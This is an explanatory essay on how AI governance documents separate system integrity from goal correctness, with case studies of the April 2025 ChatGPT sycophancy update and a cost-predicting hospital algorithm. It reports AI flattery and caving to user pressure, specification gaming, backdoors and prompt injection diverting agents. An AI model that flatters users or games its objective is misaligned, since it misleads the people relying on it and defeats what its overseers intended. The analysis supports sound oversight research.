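# System integrity and goal correctness in AI ethics and governance documents

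## The difference between an intact system and a correct goal

Two properties matter when reading the principles, laws, technical standards and official guidance that governments, companies and standards bodies publish on building and running artificial intelligence (AI). *System integrity* means that the running system is the one its owner approved, with no unauthorised change to its code, weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data or records. *Goal correctness* means that the system pursues the objective that the people it serves and affects have good reason to want. A system can be secure, private and fully logged and still pursue the wrong objective.

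One complaint about AI governance is that drafters treat an intact system as proof that its goal is correct. This hypothesis has to be checked for each text, because many drafters list both properties without relating them, and some separate them clearly. The check requires consistent terms, which are easier to follow with an invented example. Suppose a hospital buys a system that reads referral letters and decides which patient gets the next free appointment.

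### Integrity and the protections around it

Information security traditionally starts from three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies each one to AI and gives an example threat. Confidentiality means that weights, training data and user inputs stay secret, and a thief who copies the weights breaches it. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with the model, its training data or the infrastructure. A backdoor, which is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present, breaches integrity. Availability means that the system keeps running, and an attacker can disrupt it by flooding a data centre with traffic. At the hospital, the three failures would be leaked referral letters, a ranking model that someone has tampered with, and a booking screen that is down.

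Definitions of integrity vary in what they cover. The *integrity* entry in the public glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than twenty wordings. Most concern data that nobody has altered without authority. Two, from work on positioning and satellite services, concern how far a user can trust the information to be correct. This established sense of the word is close to correctness, which may partly explain why people so easily treat "intact" as if it meant "right". SEBoK's *Integrity (glossary)* (2025), a page in an online encyclopaedia of systems engineering, gives an international standard's definition that covers programs as well as data.

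NIST's definition of *system integrity* requires that a system carry out its "intended function" without impairment and that nobody manipulate it without authorisation, whether deliberately or by accident. The definition does not cover whether the intended function was well chosen, so a system that performs a badly chosen function without impairment still fully meets it.

*Tamper-resistance* is protection that makes unauthorised changes difficult or detectable. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) illustrates detection with a message from Alice to Bob. Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes to check whether noise has corrupted the message. But an eavesdropper can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. So Alice computes the number with a secret key that she shares only with Bob, and a forger without the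 key cannot produce a match. The hospital can protect its model file the same way. It can compute a keyed code when it approves the model, recompute it each time the model loads, and refuse to start the model if the codes differ. NIST's *Integrity authentication* entry describes the aim as assurance that nobody has altered the information since its creation, transmission or storage.

Some researchers use "tamper-resistance" in a stricter sense, for a model whose safeguards survive deliberate retraining by someone who has the weights. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) reported that dozens of steps of further training on harmful data could often undo the best methods then available.

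*Privacy* overlaps with confidentiality. *Identifying and Protecting Assets Against Ransomware and Other Destructive Events* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020) includes the protection of personal privacy in confidentiality. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) follows an earlier survey and treats privacy as a separate dimension of trustworthy AI, which requires that a system not leak private information. The booking system fails on privacy if it shows one patient another patient's diagnosis.

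*Auditability* means that someone else has the records and access needed to check what a system did and how its makers built it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) lists design features, organisational processes, documentation and system logs as contributing to it. If the hospital stores each letter, its score and the version of the model that scored it, an inspector can reconstruct why a particular patient waited nine weeks, but still has to decide whether nine weeks was too long. The *integrity measures* are tamper-resistance, security, privacy and auditability.

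Robustness and alignment fall outside that family. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, calls a system *robust* when it continues to behave as intended under a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar and hostile inputs. The booking system is robust if badly scanned letters, or letters padded with alarming keywords, don't distort its ranking. A system can be robust while pursuing a bad goal.

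*Alignment* is the degree to which a system's behaviour and objectives match what people intend or value. The booking system is aligned to the extent that the patients who most need an early appointment get one. Casper and Mindermann caution that scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's leading models have, so alignment research in practice concentrates on behaviour. The same difficulty applies to judging whether a learned model's goal is correct, because most evidence about its objective comes from what it does across many situations.

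### Three objects and two comparisons

A system is intact if it runs with the code, weights, data and settings that its owner approved. Its goal is correct if that approved configuration matches what people want. Even a perfect integrity result cannot show whether the goal is correct, because an integrity check only compares the running system with the approved configuration.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the integrity comparison into a formula. A user who trusts an AI system's answer needs assurance that

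$$\text{Output} = \text{Program}(\text{Input}),$$

and a suitably built computer can issue a certificate to that effect. Such a certificate is a form of *attestation*, cryptographic evidence that particular software or a particular model is running on particular hardware. With it, a patient can confirm that the hospital's approved program, working on her own referral letter, produced her place in the queue. But Program is a fixed symbol in the equation. If Program ranks patients badly, the equation holds just as well.

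Lee's (2026) working paper *AI Integrity*, which shares its short title with Banerjee and Aarne's report, builds this gap into its definition of integrity. The definition covers a system's whole ordering of values, standards of evidence and trusted sources, and requires that the ordering be protected against corruption and that outsiders be able to check it. A system that consistently applies a coherent ordering meets the definition whichever values it holds. Lee intends this, since the concept is procedural and meant to work without agreement on values. A booking system could therefore meet the definition while consistently and traceably ranking punctual patients above sick ones.

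*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) uses the term "goal integrity" for AI agents, systems that take actions through tools or other software with little step-by-step human direction. An agent has goal integrity when it pursues its authorised objective without adversarial redirection. A typical threat is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material a model reads divert it from its user's task. The name could suggest that the goal itself is sound, but the property only concerns whether the agent keeps to the objective somebody authorised. The same passage warns that internally consistent reasoning does not ensure a legitimate objective.

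What people want is the awkward object of the three, because it covers more than the owner's intent. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to AI developers who equate safety measures with a system meeting its intent. In safety engineering, she argues, the analysis has to cover harm to others that arises from the intent itself. Her example is an automated car that is required to get into the right lane for its turn. A safety requirement derived from this is that the car not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The other drivers' interests count even though they never asked for the turn, which is why the definition of goal correctness mentions the people a system *affects*.

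Casper and Mindermann call disagreement over how AI should behave a fundamentally unsolvable problem, though they point to procedures that people accept for settling it, such as voting. The hospital's staff, for example, might well argue over whether urgency should outrank time already spent waiting. Such disagreements make goal correctness harder to check than a matching code on a file, and one could object that they make it too vague to check at all. But keeping a system intact does not settle such disagreements, and some objectives are bad by every side's standards.

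Crossing the two properties gives four combinations.

| | The approved goal is right | The approved goal is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact system** | The hospital approved "most urgent first", and that is what runs. | The hospital approved "shortest average wait". The system books quick cases first, and the sickest patients wait longest. |
| **Altered system** | An intruder edits the weights so that one clinic's patients jump the queue. | An intruder makes the same edit to a system that was already ranking patients badly. |

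The bottom right-hand cell can include cases where an unauthorised change helps. Suppose a technician, without permission, replaces "shortest average wait" with "most urgent first". Integrity has failed and the approved goal is still wrong, but patients are better off. Few hospitals would want to depend on such luck, since the next unauthorised change could harm patients, but the case shows why "altered" and "harmful" need separate words.

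Lin and colleagues describe a real-world kind of system that fits the top right-hand cell, a medical AI system that is secure against data breaches but unsafe because of embedded biases. They compare it to a bank vault on unsound foundations, and conclude that neither safety nor security can make up for weakness in the other. Their dividing line differs slightly from the one above because they sort threats by intention, with accidents under safety and attacks under security. A disk fault that corrupts the booking model's weights has no attacker, so it would fall under safety in their scheme, although it is an integrity failure. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) draws the line differently again, putting accountability under security and alignment with human values under safety.

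### Two ways for a goal to be wrong

People can write the goal down badly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the word specification for conveying to a machine learning system exactly what its designers want from it. That is fairly easy for picking out traffic lights in a grid of photographs and hard for anything with nuance. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is meant to clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own dirt container. It will dump the dirt, clean it up, and dump it again. The designers should have measured how clean the floor was. This is *specification gaming*, satisfying the letter of an objective in a way that defeats its purpose. The hospital's "shortest average wait" has the same flaw, since booking the quick cases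 first brings the average down. In a less clear-cut example, Casper and Mindermann note that training a chatbot to say things users approve of can teach it to pander to their opinions.

Training can also give a model a goal other than the one people wrote. Suppose the hospital writes "most urgent first" and means it, but its supplier trains the model on ten years of past bookings, in which clerks tended to give early slots to patients who telephoned often. The model learns to favour frequent callers. Khlaaf gives the general reason, which is that the design of a machine learning model determines only how it learns, not what it will learn. The hospital approved both the written goal and the file of weights, so the mismatch between them is part of the approved configuration, and the keyed code on the file will still match every morning.

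An earlier form of this idea came from the AI company DeepMind. According to Analytics India Magazine, its researchers distinguished the ideal specification, which describes what the designers want, from the design specification, which is used to build the system.

### Verification and validation

Engineers use *verification* to check that a system meets its specification and *validation* to check that it meets the need behind the specification. If the hospital's specification is "shortest average wait", verification means measuring the average, and the system passes. Validation means finding out whether the patients who needed care soonest got it, and the system fails. In the case of the frequent callers, verification against "most urgent first" should catch the fault, provided that the testers have a measure of urgency that does not come from the same past bookings.

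Russell and colleagues describe the limits of verification, even by mathematical proof. A theorem about an AI system has the form: if the environment satisfies assumptions $\phi$, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements $\psi$. A system with such a proof can still turn out badly in two ways. The assumptions $\phi$ may be false in the real world, as when an epidemic fills the hospital with letters unlike any the designers planned for. Or the behaviour may satisfy $\psi$ and still be undesirable, possibly because $\psi$ was a mistake from the start. No proof can rule out the second possibility, because nobody has a separate formal statement of "beneficial" or "desirable" against which to prove $\psi$ correct. Russell and colleagues list security, the prevention of intentional manipulation by unauthorised parties, as a further research area, so the separation is at least a decade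 old.

Both checks are weaker in practice for learned models than for ordinary software. Khlaaf points out that static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing either do not carry over to machine learning models or have equivalents that are still in development. On validation, Tegmark and colleagues warn that a specification that suits the training and testing conditions may still reward unacceptable behaviour in new ones. They recommend deliberately searching the specification for loopholes, though finding none does not prove that none exist.

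### How much more security can buy

Some invented numbers show how the two properties combine. Let the probability that the approved goal is right be 0.7, and the probability that the system is intact be 0.95. If the two are independent, the probability that both hold is

$$0.7 \times 0.95 = 0.665.$$

If the hospital spends heavily on security and raises the probability of an intact system to 0.999, the product rises to 0.699. Even perfect security would raise it only to 0.7. Raising the probability of a right goal from 0.7 to 0.8, with security left at 0.95, would give 0.76.

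The original chance that at least one property fails is 0.335. This is the sum of 0.285 for an intact system with a wrong goal, 0.035 for an altered system with a right goal, and 0.015 for an altered system with a wrong goal. The first case makes up about 85% of the total, and it is the only one of these three cases that passes integrity checks.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes they are independent, meaning that learning the system is intact leaves the odds of a right goal unchanged. That assumption sometimes fails, for instance when an attacker who poisons the training data also damages the goal. The joint probability still changes little. If the goal has a 0.7 chance of being right and the system has a 0.95 chance of being intact, the chance of both lies between 0.65 and 0.7 however the faults are related, because it can't exceed the smaller probability and the 0.05 chance of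 alteration can reduce it by at most 0.05. Raising the 0.7 ceiling requires raising the probability that the goal is right. An integrity measure can help with this if, for example, a doctor notices from good logs who is waiting longest and the hospital then rewrites the target, though the correction also depends on the doctor's judgement about who ought to go first.

### Five labels for governance documents

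The labels below sort documents by how they relate system integrity to goal correctness. The labels are specific to this comparison, and no standard or law uses them. The sample wordings are invented.

| Label | What the drafters do | Sample wording for the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | They do not address goals. | "Suppliers must encrypt referral letters and keep access logs." |
| Equates | They claim that integrity makes a system aligned. | "A tamper-proof booking system is an aligned booking system." |
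| Substitutes | They name the risk of a wrong goal and answer it only with integrity measures. | "The system may favour the wrong patients. Suppliers must therefore sign the model file and log every booking." |
| Lists together | They require both and leave the relation unstated. | "Booking systems must be secure, private, auditable and responsive to patients' needs." |
| Separates | They require distinct evidence for each. | "Suppliers must show that the model file is unchanged. They must also show that the most urgent patients got the earliest appointments." |

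Silence is not always a fault, since a standard for encrypting disks has no reason to discuss what hospitals should want. Substitution is easy to miss because the document does mention the risk, and a reader may mistake the paragraph that follows for an answer to it. One way to tell the labels apart is to ask what a supplier must still provide after handing over a flawless security file. If the document separates the two properties, the supplier must still provide evidence about the patients. If it substitutes one for the other, the supplier has nothing more to provide. If it only lists the two together, the supplier and the hospital could interpret the text differently.

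## Two intact systems that pursued the wrong goal

Intact systems have pursued wrong goals in practice. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made the chatbot flatter users so heavily that its maker, OpenAI, withdrew the update within days. In the 2010s, US health systems chose patients for extra care using software that ranked them by expected cost. The software passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected. The published accounts of the two cases describe no intruder or unauthorised change, and the people in charge had approved both systems.

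### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, from 29 April 2025, briefly attributes the episode to too much attention to short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, from 2 May, describes the training. *Sycophancy* here means a model's tendency to please its user, whether by flattery or by endorsing doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

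GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. The last stage of each update is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The training objective is the weighted total of these signals, regardless of what OpenAI has written elsewhere about how the model should behave.

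The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

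A signal can lose its influence without anyone altering it. OpenAI's accounts give no weights, so the numbers here are invented. Let $P$ be a response's score on the primary signal, $U$ its score from user ratings, and $w$ the weight on the primary signal:

$$R = wP + (1-w)U.$$

Suppose a frank answer scores $P = 0.8$ and $U = 0.4$, and a flattering one scores $P = 0.5$ and $U = 0.9$. With $w = 0.8$, the frank answer has the higher combined score, 0.72 to 0.58, but with $w = 0.5$ the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.60. The primary signal's scores are the same in both cases, but training favours flattery once that signal's weight drops below 0.625.

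OpenAI tested the update before release. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with those of other users. The release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

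Accounts differ on how specific that warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, three of whom said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. In both accounts, the company let the favourable numbers outweigh the testers' doubts, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

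The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version had problems too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it dated from late March and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The company did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

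OpenAI then changed its release process. It committed to blocking launches over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B tests look good. It added sycophancy evaluations, planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases, and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised fuller release notes that list known limitations. Only the release notes resemble an integrity measure, while the other changes concern how the company judges behaviour.

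### Flattery in newer models

Newer models are less sycophantic on some tests, but they are still often sycophantic. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less sycophantic in the chat interface and pushed back more. It still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. In the multi-turn tests of *FIGS* (2026), GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the sycophancy cases, compared with 53.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.4% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Giving in to user pressure was the most common failure for every model.

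In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend after 2024.

Measured sycophancy depends heavily on how researchers define it and where they test for it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites Anthropic's audit of its own models, which scores unprompted excessive praise, agreement or contrition from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and Opus 5 averaged 1.77. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) used a broader definition that includes softened criticism, and tested models on interpersonal conflicts posted to a Reddit forum. ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of judgements on the consumer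 website and 63.6% through the programming interface that developers use. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, while the Chinese model DeepSeek was more sycophantic through the programming interface. Klem and Peters could not identify the cause, and they caution that their measure may count ordinary politeness as sycophancy. Most sycophancy research uses the programming interface, so it may understate how much sycophancy the public encounters.

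Reducing flattery can increase other failures. When *FIGS* used a "factual" prompt, GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy failures fell to 3.1%, but its failures on separate cases testing calibrated validation rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. How much flattery harms people is also uncertain. In an experiment with 1,500 participants, Conlon and Schwardmann found that advice from a sycophantic chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect without reversing it. The experiment covered economic decisions, mostly laboratory-style ones, so it offers limited reassurance about users in distress.

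### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The older case has a simpler mechanism and better measurements. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, Science, 2019) studied a commercial product that US health systems used to find patients for "high-risk care management", programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools like it scored roughly 200 million people a year.

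The researchers studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm computed each patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider their patients above the 55th. The researchers compared these scores with the patients' health, as measured by diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs.

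Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Their diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia were also more severe.

The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict medical spending. It predicted spending well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to getting care, mistrust of the health system and unequal treatment by doctors as likely reasons. An accurate forecast of spending therefore understated Black patients'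 needs, even though the algorithm did not use race as an input.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically identify rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation closed the gap completely using recorded health data, which a working algorithm would have to predict.

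They also trained new algorithms that differed only in the target. The table gives results for the top 3% of scores.

| Training target | Black share of the group | Share of all avoidable costs in the group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
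| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Total cost was a poor target even for an insurer with no interest in fairness. The programme existed partly to save money, but such programmes do this mainly by preventing crises. As the middle row shows, an algorithm trained on avoidable costs found more of those costs than one trained on total cost, and it also selected more Black patients.

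Doctors corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing the target reduced the bias much more. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

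### What each protection would have caught

The table gives the likely effect that flawless access control, signed software, encryption and logs would each have had on the fault at OpenAI and at the hospital.

| Protection | ChatGPT update | Hospital algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | No effect: authorised staff made and approved the change | No effect: the manufacturer chose the target |
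| Signed software | No effect on the fault; useful in the rollback | No effect |
| Encryption | No effect | No effect |
| Logs | Recorded the fault and could help trace its cause | Recorded the fault; researchers used the records to reveal it |

*Access control* limits who can change a system. A strict version, such as requiring a second person to approve any new reward signal, would probably not have stopped the April update. The update had already passed several reviews, the people who doubted it had been overruled, and another approver would have seen the same favourable test results. At the hospital, access control had no change to block, because the product was designed to predict cost.

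Signed software would have let every ChatGPT user confirm that the flattering model was the one OpenAI had approved. Signatures are more useful when engineers roll back a release, because they can check that they have restored the version they intended. In April 2025 that version was the March model, which also flattered people. Version records would also help outside testers. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5, reached through the programming interface, showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones in August 2025, and roughly the reverse in October. The testers could have used a signed version number to check whether the model had changed between the two dates, but not to judge which behaviour was preferable.

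*Encryption* keeps model weights and patient records secret from outsiders, but neither failure involved a leak. Confidentiality can also delay the discovery of a bad goal. Obermeyer and colleagues note that independent researchers can rarely examine commercial algorithms because companies keep them proprietary. For their study, they needed the scores, the training target, the health records and each patient's self-reported race. If the hospital had deleted race from its files to protect privacy, the algorithm would have made the same choices and the disparity would have been much harder to see.

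*Logs* come closest to being useful, but only when someone knows what to look for. An auditor with complete records of the hospital's scores and costs would have found accurate predictions for both races and passed the system. The researchers found the fault by comparing the scores with illness. OpenAI had its users' conversations, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were searching them for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. Good training records make it faster to diagnose a fault once someone has noticed it. After users complained, teams at OpenAI examined how they had built the update and found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked.

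### If testing counts as integrity

A security engineer could reply that integrity covers more than these four protections. NIST's definition requires a system to perform its *intended function* unimpaired, and both developers had stated a sensible intention. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, and the hospital algorithm was supposed to find people with complex health needs. On this reading, both systems lacked integrity, and a competent integrity programme, which includes testing, would have caught the failures.

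Testing could have caught both faults. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. For the hospital case, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity that compares possible training targets and helps select the least biased. AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data. But someone first had to propose chronic conditions as an alternative to cost and decide that a difference between racial groups mattered.

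The developers did test their systems, which is a problem for the objection. OpenAI ran offline evaluations and a user trial, and both looked good. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated ten widely used health algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. If integrity requires both that the running system is the approved one and that the approved version passed its developer's tests, the ChatGPT update largely meets that definition despite the testers' unease, and so does the hospital algorithm.

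To exclude these two systems, the definition of integrity has to require tests of the goal itself, so that integrity includes goal correctness. People may use the word that way, but a signed file and a complete set of logs would then be evidence for only part of integrity. A buyer would still have to ask who chose the target, what it left out and how the developer checked it against people's needs. The danger is that a supplier claims integrity in this wider sense but offers evidence only that the system is intact.

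A company can run both kinds of check in one release process without merging them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes encryption and tighter access controls for the model's checkpoints (saved copies of its weights). It also describes alignment evaluations that can block the model from internal use, and an encrypted checkpoint still has to pass them.

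## How often governance documents mention security, privacy, auditability and goals

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra covers its security work and its alignment evaluations separately. Finding out whether laws, standards and guidance usually do the same would require reading hundreds of documents to see how they connect the two. Researchers have mostly counted how many documents mention each topic instead. In the most detailed count, almost half of US federal AI documents mention security weaknesses, and about one in eighteen mentions AI systems that pursue their own goals.

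### The AGORA mapping

CSET maintains AGORA (the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive), a collection of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. According to *Introducing AGORA*, the archive launched in July 2024 with several hundred entries, which staff screen and annotate partly by hand. It includes documents that deal directly with AI and usually excludes general laws that also apply to AI.

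CSET worked with the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research group, to classify the whole archive by topic. A pilot published in October 2025 covered more than 950 documents (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2025). By the time of an update on 9 April 2026, the number was over 1,000 (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate each document against 24 kinds of risk on a three-point scale. They chose it after giving the same six documents to five models and six human reviewers and comparing the results. A score of 1 means that the document does not mention the risk. A 2 means that it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, with no specific measures. A 3, which the researchers call good coverage, requires explicit measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.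 The pilot used a five-point scale, according to learnbydoingwithsteven, a newsletter that summarised the update.

The model is supposed to count a document only if it addresses the risk itself. A law that sets up an oversight board doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it also describes how such boards might fail.

In the update, the five risks covered in the most documents are security vulnerabilities and attacks, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The five covered in the fewest include the welfare of AI systems and risks from many AI systems interacting. "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" is in neither group. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's written summary ranks these ten risks but doesn't give counts.

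*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for that risk in the federal part of the archive. It covers the 684 documents that US federal authorities proposed or enacted and whose latest major activity was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table lists the risks closest to integrity and to goals.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with good coverage |
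|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38.2% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 163 | 23.8% | 72 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12.3% | 32 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |

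Security is the most frequently mentioned of the 24 risks. AI pursuing its own goals is mentioned as often as environmental harm and exposure to toxic content. Among federal documents that mention each risk, 26% cover the goal risk well and 22% cover security well, but a four-point gap means little with only 38 documents. The two risks differ much more in how many federal documents mention them.

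### How far the federal counts reach

Hung and colleagues do not report how many documents mention both security and AI pursuing its own goals, but their totals imply that at most 38 do. At least 294 of the 332 documents that mention security therefore do not mention AI pursuing its own goals. The totals also limit how many documents can substitute integrity for goal correctness, because a document must name the risk of a wrong goal before it can answer that risk with integrity measures alone. If the classifier missed nothing, at most 38 federal documents can do this for the own-goals risk. The totals do not limit how many documents can *equate* the two properties, because a drafter can do that without naming the risk.

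However, "AI pursuing its own goals" is narrower than goal correctness. The category covers AI systems that act against ethical standards or against human goals and values, and its definition mentions reward hacking, which is closely related to specification gaming. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost would probably fall under unequal performance across groups instead. Adding both fairness categories to the own-goals category gives at most 209 documents, since some may appear in more than one category. At least 123 federal documents therefore mention security but none of these three categories.

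Many of those omissions are harmless. For example, one document in the collection is a section of a flood-forecasting act that creates a research fellowship in hydrology and suggests AI as a possible topic. Readers wouldn't expect it to discuss what goals an AI system should have. The analysis weights all documents equally, so this section counts as much as a major executive order. The 684 documents also include bills that never became law, so the figures measure what federal drafters have written about and are a poor measure of what the law requires.

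The classifier adds uncertainty of its own. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that it tends to credit documents with coverage when they merely contain governance-related language. For governance failure the problem was once so bad that an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* told readers not to rely on the result. Errors of this kind distort rare categories far more than common ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the model wrongly flags 3% of the documents that do not mention a risk, and never misses one that does. If $t$ is the true number of documents, the model reports

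$$t + 0.03\,(684 - t).$$

The true count for security would then be about 321 rather than the reported 332, a difference that hardly matters. For own goals, the true count would be about 18, less than half the reported 38.

Comparing the models with human reviewers on six documents was a reasonable way to choose between models, but six documents are too few to show whether the real error rate is close to 3%. For any single risk, the comparison yields only six judgements per model. If a model got all six right, and the six were a random sample, its true error rate could still be as high as 39% at the usual 95% confidence level. A systematic validation is still under way, according to the project's MIT AI Risk Initiative page. The gap between 332 and 38 is wide enough that it would remain even with a good deal of error, but the 38 could change substantially, and the count of 10 documents with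 good coverage even more so.

Most documents in the archive are American, and most of those are federal, so the rankings reflect what US lawmakers and agencies tend to mention rather than worldwide practice.

Auditability is hard to find in these counts because the 24 categories are risks, and auditability is a measure against risks. The nearest category, lack of transparency or interpretability, concerns whether people can understand how a system reaches its decisions, not whether an inspector can access its logs. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, also by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, counted measures in 13 frameworks. The most common type was "Testing & Auditing", with 127 entries, but it includes both inspecting records and testing behaviour, so its total does not isolate auditability either.

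### A smaller collection with the opposite ranking

Alignment ranked first in a similar exercise in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. From the AGORA figures alone, a reader would expect it to rank near the bottom.

Franklin scored 21 prominent instruments against 29 types of risk in eight categories. The instruments include the EU AI Act, the NIST risk framework, the Bletchley Declaration that governments signed in 2023, and the safety policies of several AI companies. An instrument scores 0 if it does not mention a risk, 1 if it mentions the risk without any operative provision, 2 if it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and 3 if audits, penalties or an oversight body back those provisions. The average over all 609 combinations of instrument and risk was 0.64. "Alignment & Control" had the highest category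 average at 1.04, followed by "Governance & Institutional" at 0.85 and "Security & Conflict" at 0.73.

An average of 1.04 is still low, barely more than a mention. But the order is the reverse of AGORA's, and a likely reason is the choice of instruments. Franklin chose them for prominence, geographic spread and relevance to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Drafters who write about frontier models have reason to discuss loss of control, unlike the drafter of a hydrology fellowship. Company policies scored particularly well. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and DeepMind's framework each received 2.3 in both categories, and OpenAI's received 2.0 on security and conflict.

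Removing those three companies lowers both averages but does not restore AGORA's order. Over the other 18 instruments, security and conflict averages about 0.5. Alignment and control averages between about 0.8 and 1.0, depending on OpenAI's score, which Franklin's post does not give. The EU AI Act, a binding law, also scored higher on alignment and control (1.3) than on security and conflict (0.5).

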